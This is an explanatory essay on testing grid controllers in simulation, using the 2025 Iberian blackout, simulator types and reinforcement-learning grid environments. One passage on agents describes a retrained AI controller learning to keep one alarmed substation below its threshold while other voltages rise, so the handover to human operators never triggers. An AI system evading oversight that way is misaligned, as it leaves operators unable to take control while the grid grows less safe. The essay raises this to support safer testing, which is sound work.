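# Using simulations of physical systems to find agents and failure modes before deployment

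## Why a simulated system stands in for a real one

Engineers commonly study a new machine or control system in a computer simulation of its operating environment before they put it to work. They do this for spacecraft, aircraft, driverless cars and much of the equipment on electricity grids. In a simulation, they can see how the system fails without real damage. They can also run experiments to learn which parts of the system would adapt if circumstances changed.

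Power grids show why simulation is needed. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. Rising voltage caused power stations to disconnect to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand and ran out of time. An expert panel investigated for most of a year, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists automatic switching of the reactors among its recommendations.

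Suppose a grid company takes that advice and buys a controller (a device or program that sets some quantity in a physical system) that connects and disconnects reactors without waiting for an operator. The company is buying it for afternoons like that of 28 April, so it needs to know what the controller will do on one. But nobody will let the company push a real grid to the edge of a blackout to find out. A bad controller could also be worse than none, because disconnecting reactors at the wrong moment would add to the rise in voltage.

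More ambitious software raises the same problem. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy programme that funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Such tools also bring new security and safety concerns, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

### The electricity involved

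Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Transmission lines, which carry large amounts of power over long distances, run at very high voltage to waste less energy as heat. The main Spanish network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and operators elsewhere in Europe keep such networks between 380 and 420 kV. When one line disconnects, the power it carried shifts immediately to the others.

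Grids use alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of full cycles per second, 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. According to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), frequency measures the balance between supply and demand, and it can drop when a large power plant or line fails. The heavy spinning rotors of conventional power stations slow the drop, an effect engineers call inertia. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place, and distant power stations can do little to correct a local voltage problem.

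Power on an alternating-current grid has two components. Active power, in megawatts (MW), does the work of turning motors and heating ovens. Reactive power, in megavars (Mvar), flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse in each cycle, and it delivers no energy on balance. It matters because it moves the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as a shunt reactor, pulls the local voltage down, and equipment that supplies it pushes the voltage up. For a single circuit with effective voltage $V$ and current $I$, whose waves are out of step by an angle $\varphi$,

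$$P = VI\cos\varphi, \qquad Q = VI\sin\varphi,$$

where $P$ is active power, $Q$ is reactive power and $\cos\varphi$ is the power factor.

Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power $Q$ proportional to their active power $P$. A plant that produces 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 can absorb about 20 Mvar, but if its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, regardless of the voltage. The slides for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) list this as one cause of the blackout. The panel was set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

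Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. According to NERC (2023), the North American reliability body, software controls in the inverter determine how the plant responds to events on the grid. NREL points out that many details of these controls are proprietary and that bugs and unexpected behaviour are possible. These problems make inverters difficult to simulate.

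A protection relay measures voltage or current at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. Engineers then say the equipment has tripped. Tripping protects the equipment from damage but sometimes harms the grid. A disturbance is a sudden event on the grid, such as a short circuit or the loss of a power station.

All of these factors were present in Spain. From 12:32:00, voltages rose while large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost another 928 MW across several regions. Some relays had lower limits than the rules required, so their plants disconnected too early. By 12:33:24, the last link to France had disconnected.

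### Simulators, and what it means to trust one

A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system changes over time. For the reactor controller, it would contain a component model of every generator, line and solar plant that matters. A component model is the set of equations and settings that represent one device. The program would combine these models to compute how the voltage changes from moment to moment. The broader term "testbed" covers any simulator or laboratory set-up in which people can try a system and make it fail without harm.

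A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, with its own cause and course. Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation falls short and the frequency drops. According to POWER Magazine, these schemes activated as designed on 28 April but could not stop the collapse, because the failure mode was a cascade of overvoltage trips and the schemes' designers had planned mainly for shortages. A tester who had simulated only shortages would have passed the schemes.

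Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the aspects of a real system's behaviour that matter to the question being asked. A simulator that models frequency well but voltage crudely may be good enough for studying the loss of a power station but is useless for studying the reactor controller. A simulator can therefore be faithful only for a particular question, and arguments about whether one is "realistic" tend to stay unresolved until someone specifies that question.

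Engineers check a simulator in two ways, which the engineering magazine Machine Design describes in explaining the standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Verification checks whether the simulator solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its output with measurements of the real system. A simulator can pass verification and still misrepresent the real system if its equations leave out something that matters or contain a wrong setting.

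NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) ties validation to the "intended uses" of a simulation and describes a domain of validation, the range of inputs for which the simulator's responses compare well with a referent. The referent may be data from the real system, data from a similar one, theory, or a more detailed simulation. A grid simulator that has matched ten years of data from ordinary afternoons is validated only for ordinary afternoons. The reactor controller is most useful outside the domain of validation, where measurements are scarce.

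A simulated finding transfers if it also holds on the real system. MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* describes a simple case in which Charles Dawson and Chuchu Fan ran a failure-finding algorithm on a simulated robot arm that had to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. The algorithm predicted specific failures, such as toppling the bottle or not quite reaching it, and the real arm failed in those ways in the laboratory. With the algorithm's suggested fix, the real arm succeeded. On a simulated regional power grid, the same algorithm found that the failure of a second power line on top of a first could cause a complete blackout. That result could not be repeated in the laboratory, so the evidence for transfer comes from the robot arm, and extending it to the grid depends on how good the grid simulation was.

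### Harm and rarity

The most obvious reason to test a controller on a simulated system is that real failures hurt people. No test could justify risking a failure as large as the Iberian blackout, which cut off power to more than 50 million people, some of them for as long as 16 hours. According to Dalrymple (2025) in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, the blackout caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in economic damage.

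Waiting for a failure to happen naturally would take a long time. Keith Bell, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), counts an average of one or two major outages a year worldwide. Particular failure modes are rarer still. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first in which a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage led to a blackout in continental Europe's connected grid. Before then, a company that had monitored the reactor controller there for decades would have had no data on how it behaves in this kind of blackout.

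It is tempting to read a long clean record as proof of safety. Statisticians have a simple way to say how much it proves. Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that $n$ independent trials have produced no failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has sunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

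The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this result the Rule of Three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and traces it to the statistician Hanley in 1983. It also warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

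If a controller must fail less than once per million hours and each hour counts as a trial, the $3/n$ bound has to fall to one in a million. That takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years for one controller. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the time required to about 540 years. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear standards often demand less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. By the same rule, showing that would take 30,000 years of operation without a failure.

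Some industries can build up operating hours quickly by running many copies at once. A maker of brake parts, for example, can collect 342 years of use in a day. But a national grid has few copies of a component as central as a voltage controller, and their failures are not independent because they share software and weather. The hours of a single controller are not fully independent either, because a hundred mild spring afternoons are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If the supplier updates the software, much of the old record no longer counts because it comes from a different program.

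A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a hundred computers would cover 3 million hours of grid operation in 30 hours. However, the resulting bound applies to the simulated failure rate. If the people who built the simulation left out a kind of disturbance, or made it ten times too rare, the bound could be wrong for the real grid, even after 3 million simulated hours without a failure. Most of those hours would also be uneventful, a problem that Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) call the curse of rarity in *Simulation and AI for Critical Infrastructure*. Engineers usually respond by steering a simulation towards conditions likely to cause failures instead of waiting for them to arise.

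Dalrymple argues that because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, an AI system that controls a grid should come with a mathematical proof that it will stay within safe limits. He is right that tests alone are not enough, but the proof would be about a mathematical description of the grid, and he says himself that it holds only while real conditions match that description. Someone would therefore still have to validate the description against the real grid, as they would a simulation.

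### Experiments that a live grid does not permit

A simulation's speed is more useful because testers can also return the simulation to an earlier state. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car that approached a pedestrian crossing. Their testing program could reset the simulation to its starting state, advance it by one step, and check whether a collision had happened or time had run out. The program also controlled everything that would otherwise have been random, including how the pedestrians moved and how much noise the car's sensors picked up, so the same list of choices always led to the same situation. A tester who finds a collision can therefore return to the moment just before it and try something else, as often as necessary. A real system can be slow and difficult to restart. Spain's transmission grid took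 until about four o'clock the next morning, and several regional attempts failed on the way.

A simulation can also record every variable it computes, whereas investigators of real blackouts have much less data. POWER Magazine reports that 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units in Spain reduced output quickly or disconnected "for unknown reasons" in the last minute or so before the blackout. Grid operators could not observe most rooftop solar systems, so the panel had to infer their behaviour partly from the data of two inverter manufacturers. The panel needed until October 2025 to collect and order the evidence and publish its factual report. A simulator could record when every rooftop system tripped, but those times would depend on the trip voltages someone had entered. If those voltages were guesses, the recorded times may be wrong.

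Simulations help people understand a failure mainly by letting them change one cause and hold the others still. After the blackout, some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, since solar plants have no heavy rotors. The panel reran the event in simulation with much more inertia, and Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Other simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. People can't make these comparisons on the real grid, because the blackout of 28 April happened once, with many causes present together.

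These results deserve considerable trust, though less than a measurement. The panel could compare its simulation of the actual event with recordings from the day, but it could not check the version with extra inertia this way because that event never happened. Still, the finding has a physical explanation that does not depend on fine detail. Generators were tripping on high voltage, and the trips weakened the forces that keep a grid synchronized faster than additional rotating mass could compensate.

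### Which parts are agents, and how the system fails

People use a testbed to answer two questions, which are best kept separate. The first is how the system can fail. For the reactor controller, the answer would be a set of failure modes, each with the disturbances that trigger it and a rough idea of how likely those disturbances are. The second, less obvious question is which parts of the system are agents.

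*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently, and also gives a formal version of this definition. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it is not an agent either, because its rule for responding doesn't change when the consequences do. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold.

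Like the thermostat, many AI controllers do not count as agents by this test once their training is over. Kenton and colleagues consider reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The finished program usually follows a policy, a fixed rule for choosing an action in each situation, and will not adapt. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, so the program together with its training does count as an agent. A company that retrains its controller every month therefore has an agent on its grid, even if the software does not change between retrainings.

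This matters for safety because agents adapt to safeguards. Suppose the grid company adds an alarm that hands control from the reactor controller to a human operator whenever the voltage at a certain substation passes 430 kV. If the controller follows a fixed rule, engineers can add the alarm in simulation, run the bad afternoons again and trust the result. But if the company retrains the controller regularly and lowers its score each time an operator takes over, training will favour any policy that keeps that substation below 430 kV, including one that lets the voltage at neighbouring substations run higher. The alarm would then stop triggering even though the grid had become less safe.

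Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before agents settle on a policy, which they can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which they can't. Adding the alarm to a finished controller for one simulated afternoon is the second kind. It shows how the old policy performs with the alarm but gives no evidence about the policy the next round of training will produce. An engineer who hasn't noticed that the controller is part of an agent will run this test and mistake a good result for evidence about the retrained controller.

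The agent may also be a person rather than the new device. Solar plant operators change their output when prices change, and the panel counted fast swings from market schedules among the conditions behind the blackout. A simulator that replays last year's solar output as a fixed curve leaves out the operators' response to prices. If the company uses it to test a new charge on rapid changes of output, the simulated plants will carry on as before, while the real owners will look for the cheapest way around the charge.

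Finding out whether a system is an agent requires an experiment in which we change what its actions do, let it adapt, and see whether its decision rule changes. For the reactor controller, we could make the reactors raise the voltage when they should lower it, and keep them that way through several rounds of retraining. Doing this on a live grid would be sabotage, but in a simulator it only requires changing one sign in a component model.

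## Choosing a simulator for an electrical system

A grid company that wants to test its reactor controller can choose between several kinds of simulator. A steady-state power flow computes where the grid settles. A phasor simulation shows how it gets there over some seconds, and an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation computes the voltage and current waveforms. A joint simulation connects one of these to a simulator of the grid's communications or its electricity market. More detailed simulations take more computing time and require more data about the equipment, so it makes sense to use the least detailed simulator that can still show the failure being tested for.

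### Steady-state power flow

For this purpose a grid is a set of nodes, where equipment connects, joined by lines and transformers. The user enters how much power each generator produces and each customer consumes. The program then looks for voltages at which the power balances at every node. At node $i$ the balance is

$$P_i = V_i \sum_k V_k \left(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}\right),$$

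$$Q_i = V_i \sum_k V_k \left(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik} - B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}\right).$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the active and reactive power that the equipment at node $i$ feeds into the grid, so a node with only customers has a negative $P_i$. $V_i$ is the effective voltage, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the angle by which the voltage wave at node $i$ leads the wave at node $k$. The constants $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ come from the electrical properties of the lines. The sum runs over the node and its neighbours. Both equations follow from Kirchhoff's current law, under which the total current entering a node equals the total current leaving it. The program starts with estimated voltages, computes how far each node is from balance, and adjusts the voltages until the errors are negligible.

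Time does not appear in these equations. To simulate a day, the program solves them for the supply and demand at a series of times, often 5 or 30 minutes apart. Each solution takes little computation, so engineers can check thousands of situations.

Power flow can already tell the grid company something about its reactors. Suppose that, seen from one 400 kV node, the rest of the grid behaves like a single reactance $X$ of 16 ohms. (Reactance is the opposition to alternating current that comes from electric and magnetic fields.) Connecting a reactor that absorbs 150 Mvar lowers the voltage there by roughly

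$$\frac{XQ}{V} = \frac{16 \times 150}{400} = 6 \text{ kV}.$$

Disconnecting a reactor raises the voltage by the same amount that connecting it lowers it, so the company can check whether it has enough reactors in the right places before considering the software that switches them.

A simpler version assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, that lines have no resistance and that the angles are small. In suitable units, the balance shrinks to

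$$P_i = \sum_k B_{ik}\,(\theta_i - \theta_k).$$

Engineers call this DC power flow, although the grid it describes still runs on alternating current. It is linear and very fast to solve. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a contest in which AI controllers must prevent overloaded lines, and describes DC power flow as a good approximation for that purpose. DC power flow would be no use for the reactor controller, because it leaves out reactive power and fixes every voltage in advance.

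Power flow is best at showing overloads. An engineer removes a line, solves again, and sees which other lines now carry too much power. Removing those lines and repeating the calculation gives a rough picture of a cascade. The full equations also show voltages outside their limits. Sometimes the program finds no solution, which can mean that no set of voltages would let the grid deliver the power, a sign of voltage collapse. It can also mean that the solving method missed a solution that exists, so someone has to check which of the two happened.

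Power flow cannot show frequency, oscillations, or anything else that happens between settled states. On 28 April, two of Spain's large losses of generation occurred within about two seconds of each other. A sequence of power flows could show that each loss raised the voltage. But to predict which relay would trip next, an engineer also needs to know how the voltage changed between the losses and each relay's trip delay.

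### Phasor simulation and the swing equation

A phasor is a complex number that stands for a wave. Its length gives the wave's effective size and its angle gives the phase. Phasor simulation lets these numbers change over time but assumes that the lines settle instantly after every change. At each step the program solves

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, V), \qquad 0 = I(x, V) - YV.$$

The list $x$ holds everything that takes time to change, such as rotor speeds, turbine valve positions and the internal states of controllers. $V$ is now the list of voltage phasors, $I$ is the current the equipment feeds in, and the matrix $Y$ contains the same line constants as the power flow. In effect, the program solves the network again at every time step as the state of the machines changes. Engineers also call this RMS or transient stability simulation.

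The most important of the moving parts is the rotor. Let $S$ be a generator's rated power and $H$ its inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning rotor could supply that rated power. The stored energy at normal frequency $f_0$ is then $HS$. Since the energy grows with the square of the speed, at frequency $f$ it is $HS(f/f_0)^2$. It rises when the turbine puts in more power ($P_m$) than the generator sends out ($P_e$), and differentiating near normal speed gives the swing equation:

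$$\frac{2HS}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt} = P_m - P_e.$$

A second equation, $d\delta/dt = 2\pi(f - f_0)$, describes how the rotor's angle $\delta$ changes. If the angles of two groups of generators keep drifting apart, the groups have lost synchronism, as the generators in Spain and Portugal did with those in the rest of Europe.

Take a 50 Hz grid whose running generators have a combined rating of 25 GW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. A power station producing 1 GW disconnects. Before any turbine has had time to respond, frequency falls at

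$$\frac{1 \times 50}{2 \times 4 \times 25} = 0.25 \text{ Hz per second}.$$

Suppose that someone entered the 4 seconds years ago and that solar plants have since replaced many of the heavy machines, so the true constant is now 2 seconds. The real frequency falls at 0.5 Hz per second. Small power stations often have a relay that disconnects them when frequency changes too fast, because a fast change can mean that their part of the network has separated from the rest. If the relays are set at 0.4 Hz per second, they trip on the real grid but not in the simulation. If they disconnect another 0.5 GW, the shortfall grows to 1.5 GW and frequency falls at about 0.75 Hz per second, which may trip more relays. The simulation's user sees only a mild dip and a recovery.

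The acceptable error in the inertia constant depends on the relay's threshold. Frequency falls at the threshold rate of 0.4 Hz per second when the constant is 2.5 seconds. If the simulator uses 4 seconds and the true value is 2.6, the simulated frequency falls much too slowly, but the simulation is still right that the relay doesn't trip. If the true value is 2.4, the relay trips and the simulation is wrong. A more detailed simulator would not have helped, since it would contain the same swing equation and the same wrong constant.

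Phasor simulation can handle very large grids. In *Validation of Power System Transient Stability Results*, Shetye (2011) used a simulation of the western North American grid with about 17,000 nodes and 3,000 generators. The standard time step was a quarter of a cycle, about 4 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of grid time took 7,200 steps. The step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the simulation, and Shetye reports a rule of thumb that it should be no more than a quarter or a fifth of the shortest time constant. One commercial program had an option to lengthen any time constant that was too short for the step, which keeps the calculation stable but makes the simulated device respond more slowly than the real one.

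Phasor simulation assumes that lines settle instantly, which introduces an error. *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models* (Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues, 2023) explains that this error grows with the speed of the change relative to the grid's own frequency. For rotors swinging at about 2 Hz, it is around 3%. By the same proportion, a 10 Hz oscillation on a 50 Hz grid would give an error of about 20%. The paper advises against using phasor programs for anything faster than 10 Hz. The most common version also represents all three phases of the grid by one, which works only while the phases are balanced, so simulating a short circuit on a single phase requires an extended version.

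Many inverters must measure frequency from the local voltage and act on that measurement, whereas a heavy rotor sets the frequency at its own node. In a phasor simulation, the voltage angle can jump the instant a line trips because the simulation models the network without delay. Lara and colleagues point out that such simplifications can distort the measured frequency and therefore the inverter's simulated response.

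Phasor simulation can still work for grids with many inverters. *Zero-inertia Systems* (2020) derives conditions on the control settings under which phasor simulation can show how inverters share a change in load, even with no spinning generators. Phasor simulation also works well for much of what the reactor controller does. Voltages on 28 April rose over tens of seconds, so a simulation with millisecond steps can follow the plants cutting their output, the relays timing out and the controller responding. The simulation needs component models that include the plants' fixed power factor and the true trip voltages.

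### EMT simulation

An EMT simulation drops the assumption that lines settle instantly. For one phase of a line with resistance $R$ and inductance $L$ (the property that makes a current slow to change), the current $i$ obeys

$$L\,\frac{di}{dt} = v_1 - v_2 - Ri,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the voltages at the two ends at that instant. A similar equation gives the voltage at each end as the line's capacitance charges and discharges. The simulator solves such equations for all three phases, together with the equations of every machine and inverter.

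It is easy to see from here exactly what phasor simulation leaves out. Let us write the current and voltages of a balanced line as phasors that turn at the grid's angular frequency $\omega$. The equation becomes

$$L\,\frac{dI}{dt} = V_1 - V_2 - (R + j\omega L)\,I,$$

where $j$ is the square root of $-1$. So far this is exact. Phasor simulation then sets the left-hand side to zero, which leaves $I = (V_1 - V_2)/(R + j\omega L)$, Ohm's law for alternating current. The discarded term describes how the current adjusts after a sudden change. It hardly matters to a rotor that takes a second to swing, but it can matter a lot to an inverter whose control loops act within milliseconds.

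EMT simulation can therefore show fast control loops in neighbouring inverters working against each other. It can show sub-synchronous resonance, in which the network exchanges energy with, for example, a turbine shaft at a frequency below the grid's. It also shows distorted waves and brief voltage peaks that are lost when the voltage is averaged into an effective value. For the reactor controller, an EMT simulation could show whether switching a reactor produces a spike that trips a nearby solar plant.

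EMT simulation takes a lot of computing. *PowerSimulationsDynamics.jl* (2023) tested a 144-node grid in PSCAD, a widely used EMT program, with a step of 25 microseconds. At that step size, simulating 30 seconds of grid time takes 1.2 million steps, about 170 times as many as in Shetye's phasor runs. Each step also takes more computing, because a standard three-phase line adds nine changing quantities to an EMT simulation and none to a phasor simulation. According to *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026), the computing required has limited EMT simulation of large grids, and many operators still rely on phasor programs.

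The difficulty is that the fastest device sets the time step for the whole simulation. A turbine valve that takes ten seconds to move still has to be simulated in steps short enough for an inverter that reacts in a thousandth of a second. Mathematicians call such systems stiff, and Jia and colleagues describe a curse of stiffness in grid simulation. Some methods stay stable with larger steps, but they have to solve a large set of equations at each one. Lara and colleagues note that, in the worst case, this work grows with the cube of the number of changing quantities, so doubling the size of the grid could make each step require eight times as much computation.

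Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation EMT studies require. Many studies of whole grids leave out the inverters' individual switching operations, which occur thousands of times a second, and keep only their average effect. *A Heterogeneous Multiscale Method for Efficient Simulation of Power Systems* (2025) proposes alternating between the full equations and an automatically simplified set that permits longer time steps, and tests the method on a standard 39-node grid. *PowerSimulationsDynamics.jl* uses a frame of reference that rotates with the grid, in which a steady wave becomes a constant, so the program can take long steps when little is happening. Its results agreed with PSCAD's almost exactly on the 144-node grid, though the computation times differed considerably. The benefit of the rotating frame mostly disappears when the three phases are unbalanced.

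Data can be a harder obstacle than computing time. An EMT simulation of a solar plant must reproduce the behaviour of the plant's proprietary control software, but the manufacturer may supply only a sealed model of it. *Methodologies for offshore wind power plants stability analysis* (2024) warns that such models from different suppliers can require different time steps and may run only in particular programs. If a supplier leaves one of the plant's protective functions out of the model, the simulated plant will stay connected through a disturbance that trips the real one, even with microsecond time steps. Investigators have found this mismatch on real grids.

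### Adding communications or a market

Some failures start outside the electrical equipment. The reactor controller acts on measurements that reach it over a communications network. If voltage is rising by 2 kV per second and the readings arrive 3 seconds late, the controller acts on a figure that is already 6 kV too low. Writing $x$ for the state of the grid, $\tau$ for the delay, $h$ for the measurement and $\pi$ for the controller's rule, the action at time $t$ is

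$$u(t) = \pi\big(h(x(t-\tau))\big).$$

If the delay $\tau$ is constant and known, any grid simulator can include it. A joint simulation is needed when the delay depends on traffic, broken equipment or an attacker, who may also change the measurements.

In *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, Bader, Sen and colleagues built a system of this kind called Wattson. It connects a steady-state power flow to an emulated network that runs real communications software and real attack tools. A network simulation that only jumps from one message to the next could run faster than real time, but its builder would have to know in advance how each program behaves, which is unrealistic for malware. They ran attacks on a simulated distribution grid with 475 electrical and 239 communications devices, and compared Wattson with a physical testbed by repeating an attack on both.

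Bader and colleagues use power flow, which calculates the state in which the grid settles after an attacker opens a set of breakers. This limits what their simulated attacks can reveal, because power flow leaves out the seconds before the grid settles, when frequency and voltage relays might act. They accept this limit because simulating those seconds would require precise data on every component and often special hardware. Their choice seems reasonable for studying overloads on a distribution grid, but much less so for studying an attack that disconnects a large share of a country's generation.

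Joining a grid to a market requires a different second program. Generating companies offer power at prices of their choice, and the market operator buys the cheapest mix that the lines can carry:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i c_i p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = D, \quad |f_\ell(p)| \le \bar f_\ell .$$

Here $p_i$ is the output bought from company $i$, $c_i$ its offered price, $D$ total demand, and $f_\ell$ the flow on line $\ell$, with limit $\bar f_\ell$. The flows usually come from a DC power flow calculation. The solution also gives a price at each node, which rises where lines at their limits block cheaper power. A market step typically covers about half an hour and takes little compute to solve.

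A company games the market when it profits by exploiting these rules, for example by raising its price when it knows a full line keeps its competitors out. To show this, a simulation needs bidders that change their offers when the consequences change. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, simulate five companies on a grid of five nodes. When all five bid the highest permitted markup, their combined profit was £598,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when they bid their true costs. The size of this gap is not a reliable estimate for a real market, because demand $D$ is fixed in the clearing problem, so no customer buys less when the price rises.

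### Environments built for training controllers

Researchers who train AI controllers usually use an environment, which is a simulator wrapped in a standard interface. At each step the environment gives the controller a description of the grid, accepts an action, computes the result and returns a score. These researchers call any program that chooses the actions an "agent", including fixed rules that would not count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

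RTE, the French transmission operator, built Grid2Op mainly for a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each step usually represents five minutes. The controller can switch lines, change how equipment connects within a substation, adjust the output of power stations, use batteries, and alter voltages through generator settings or devices such as reactors. A run ends in failure if a customer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution.

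Grid2Op gets its physics from a separate solver that the user plugs in. In theory, this can be any solver, from DC power flow to a full simulation of transients. With the usual steady-state solver, Grid2Op has to imitate protection relays by disconnecting a line after it has been overloaded for too many steps, or at once if the overload is extreme. Its developers aim to represent decisions that a human operator could make today, roughly minute by minute, and leave fast automatic controls to the solver. They describe Grid2Op as a research testbed, untested in production.

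The contest that Kelly and colleagues describe was even narrower. The environment kept voltages in range and supply equal to demand, so the AI controller only had to prevent overloads. The environment also left out protection that acts within milliseconds. These were sensible choices for a contest about rerouting power, but they excluded the failure mode of 28 April, because voltage could not rise uncontrollably and because the whole collapse would have fitted inside one five-minute step. A controller could do very well in the contest without its builders learning anything about overvoltage cascades.

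The word "dynamics" can be misleading. Kelly and colleagues write that the environment simulates "power system dynamics", and papers on reinforcement learning commonly use the word for any rule that leads from one step to the next. Power engineers usually use it to mean the movement of rotors and controls over milliseconds and seconds, which a steady-state solver does not compute.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned Grid2Op into a standard set of 39 tasks with the help of several grid operators. The controller has to keep a grid running for a simulated month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps. In 32 of the tasks it switches lines and rearranges substations, and in the other seven it changes the output of generators and batteries. Rearranging a substation costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the substation's size. A substation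 with four lines, two generators and a customer has 55, and a single large one can have more than 65,000. The easiest tasks therefore offer only 50 actions, which the researchers selected by testing how long the grid kept running after each.

A grid in RL2Grid fails when it cannot meet demand or breaks into islands. An overloaded line disconnects after two steps (ten minutes). Some versions of the tasks add explicit safety limits, under which unmet demand and islands must never occur and overloads count against a monthly budget. This distinction is useful because a line can usually survive a short overload, but even a brief blackout is a failure.

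Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their largest grid has 118 substations, whereas real grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The supply and demand data are synthetic. Real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect, and they cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar (a conductor where circuits meet in a substation). The environment also models some equipment crudely, including batteries and the transformers that steer power between lines.

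The omission that worries me most for safety is a full test of N-1 security, the requirement that a grid survive the loss of any single component. RL2Grid disconnects lines at random, so a controller may get through the month because the simulator never disconnected the line whose loss would have caused a blackout. Marchesini and colleagues propose checking every loss, or using an adversary that looks for the controller's weak points.

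PowerZooJax covers more kinds of decision with simpler steps. Besides the market, it has tasks in which a controller turns 54 generators on and off, shifts customers' demand, coordinates batteries and solar inverters, or schedules work in a data centre with its own power supply. Each run covers one day, in five-minute steps for the data-centre task and half-hour steps for the others. The two transmission tasks, including the market, use DC power flow. The two distribution tasks use a full power flow for tree-shaped networks, and the data-centre task uses a simple balance of power and heat.

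PowerZooJax keeps a running count of failures, which include overloaded lines, voltages more than 6% above or below nominal, and reserve shortages. This count is separate from the controller's reward, so a good financial result cannot hide a safety violation. The count does not simulate how an overload would cascade, so someone still has to work out what each violation would have led to.

The main attraction of PowerZooJax is speed. Pan and colleagues run the grid calculation and the training on one graphics processor. They completed 5 million steps of the market task in 67 seconds, compared with 9,602 seconds for the faster of two set-ups that ran the grid calculation on an ordinary processor. The gain was only eightfold for the data centre, whose physics already took little computation. They call PowerZooJax a benchmark suite, not a simulator ready for deployment. They say its grids are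 small, its treatment of uncertainty is limited and its operating rules are simplified, and they warn that a strong result does not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

A company could still use such an environment to train its reactor controller on years of simulated power flows, which take little compute, and then test the controller in a phasor simulation with realistic relays. It should not treat the training environment's failure count as the controller's failure rate.

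### Matching the simulator to the question

It makes sense to run many cases in a fast simulator and repeat the worrying ones in a detailed one. This only works if the fast simulator errs toward false alarms rather than missed failures. A power flow model without voltage relays will mark every afternoon that ends in an overvoltage cascade as safe, so engineers will never rerun those afternoons in the detailed simulator. To catch such misses, they should also use the detailed simulator to rerun some of the cases that looked safe, especially those close to a relay's limit.

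The table gives a starting point. It assumes that the settings are right and that the component models include the protection that matters.

| Question | Least detailed simulator that can answer it | When to use more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Will losing one line overload another? | Steady-state power flow, often the DC version | Phasor simulation, if the order of trips within seconds matters |
| Will the voltage collapse? | Full AC power flow, to see whether the grid has a workable voltage at all | Phasor simulation, to follow the collapse or an overvoltage cascade |
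| Will the grid oscillate? | Phasor simulation, for swings slower than about 10 Hz | EMT simulation, for faster swings and for inverter controls that disturb each other |
| Will inverters trip in a disturbance? | Phasor simulation, if the trip depends on a sustained change in voltage or frequency | EMT simulation, if it depends on the shape of the wave or on fast controls |
| Can companies game the market? | Market clearing with DC power flow and bidders that adapt | Market clearing with AC power flow, if a company could profit from a local voltage problem |

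## Checking the simulator against the real system

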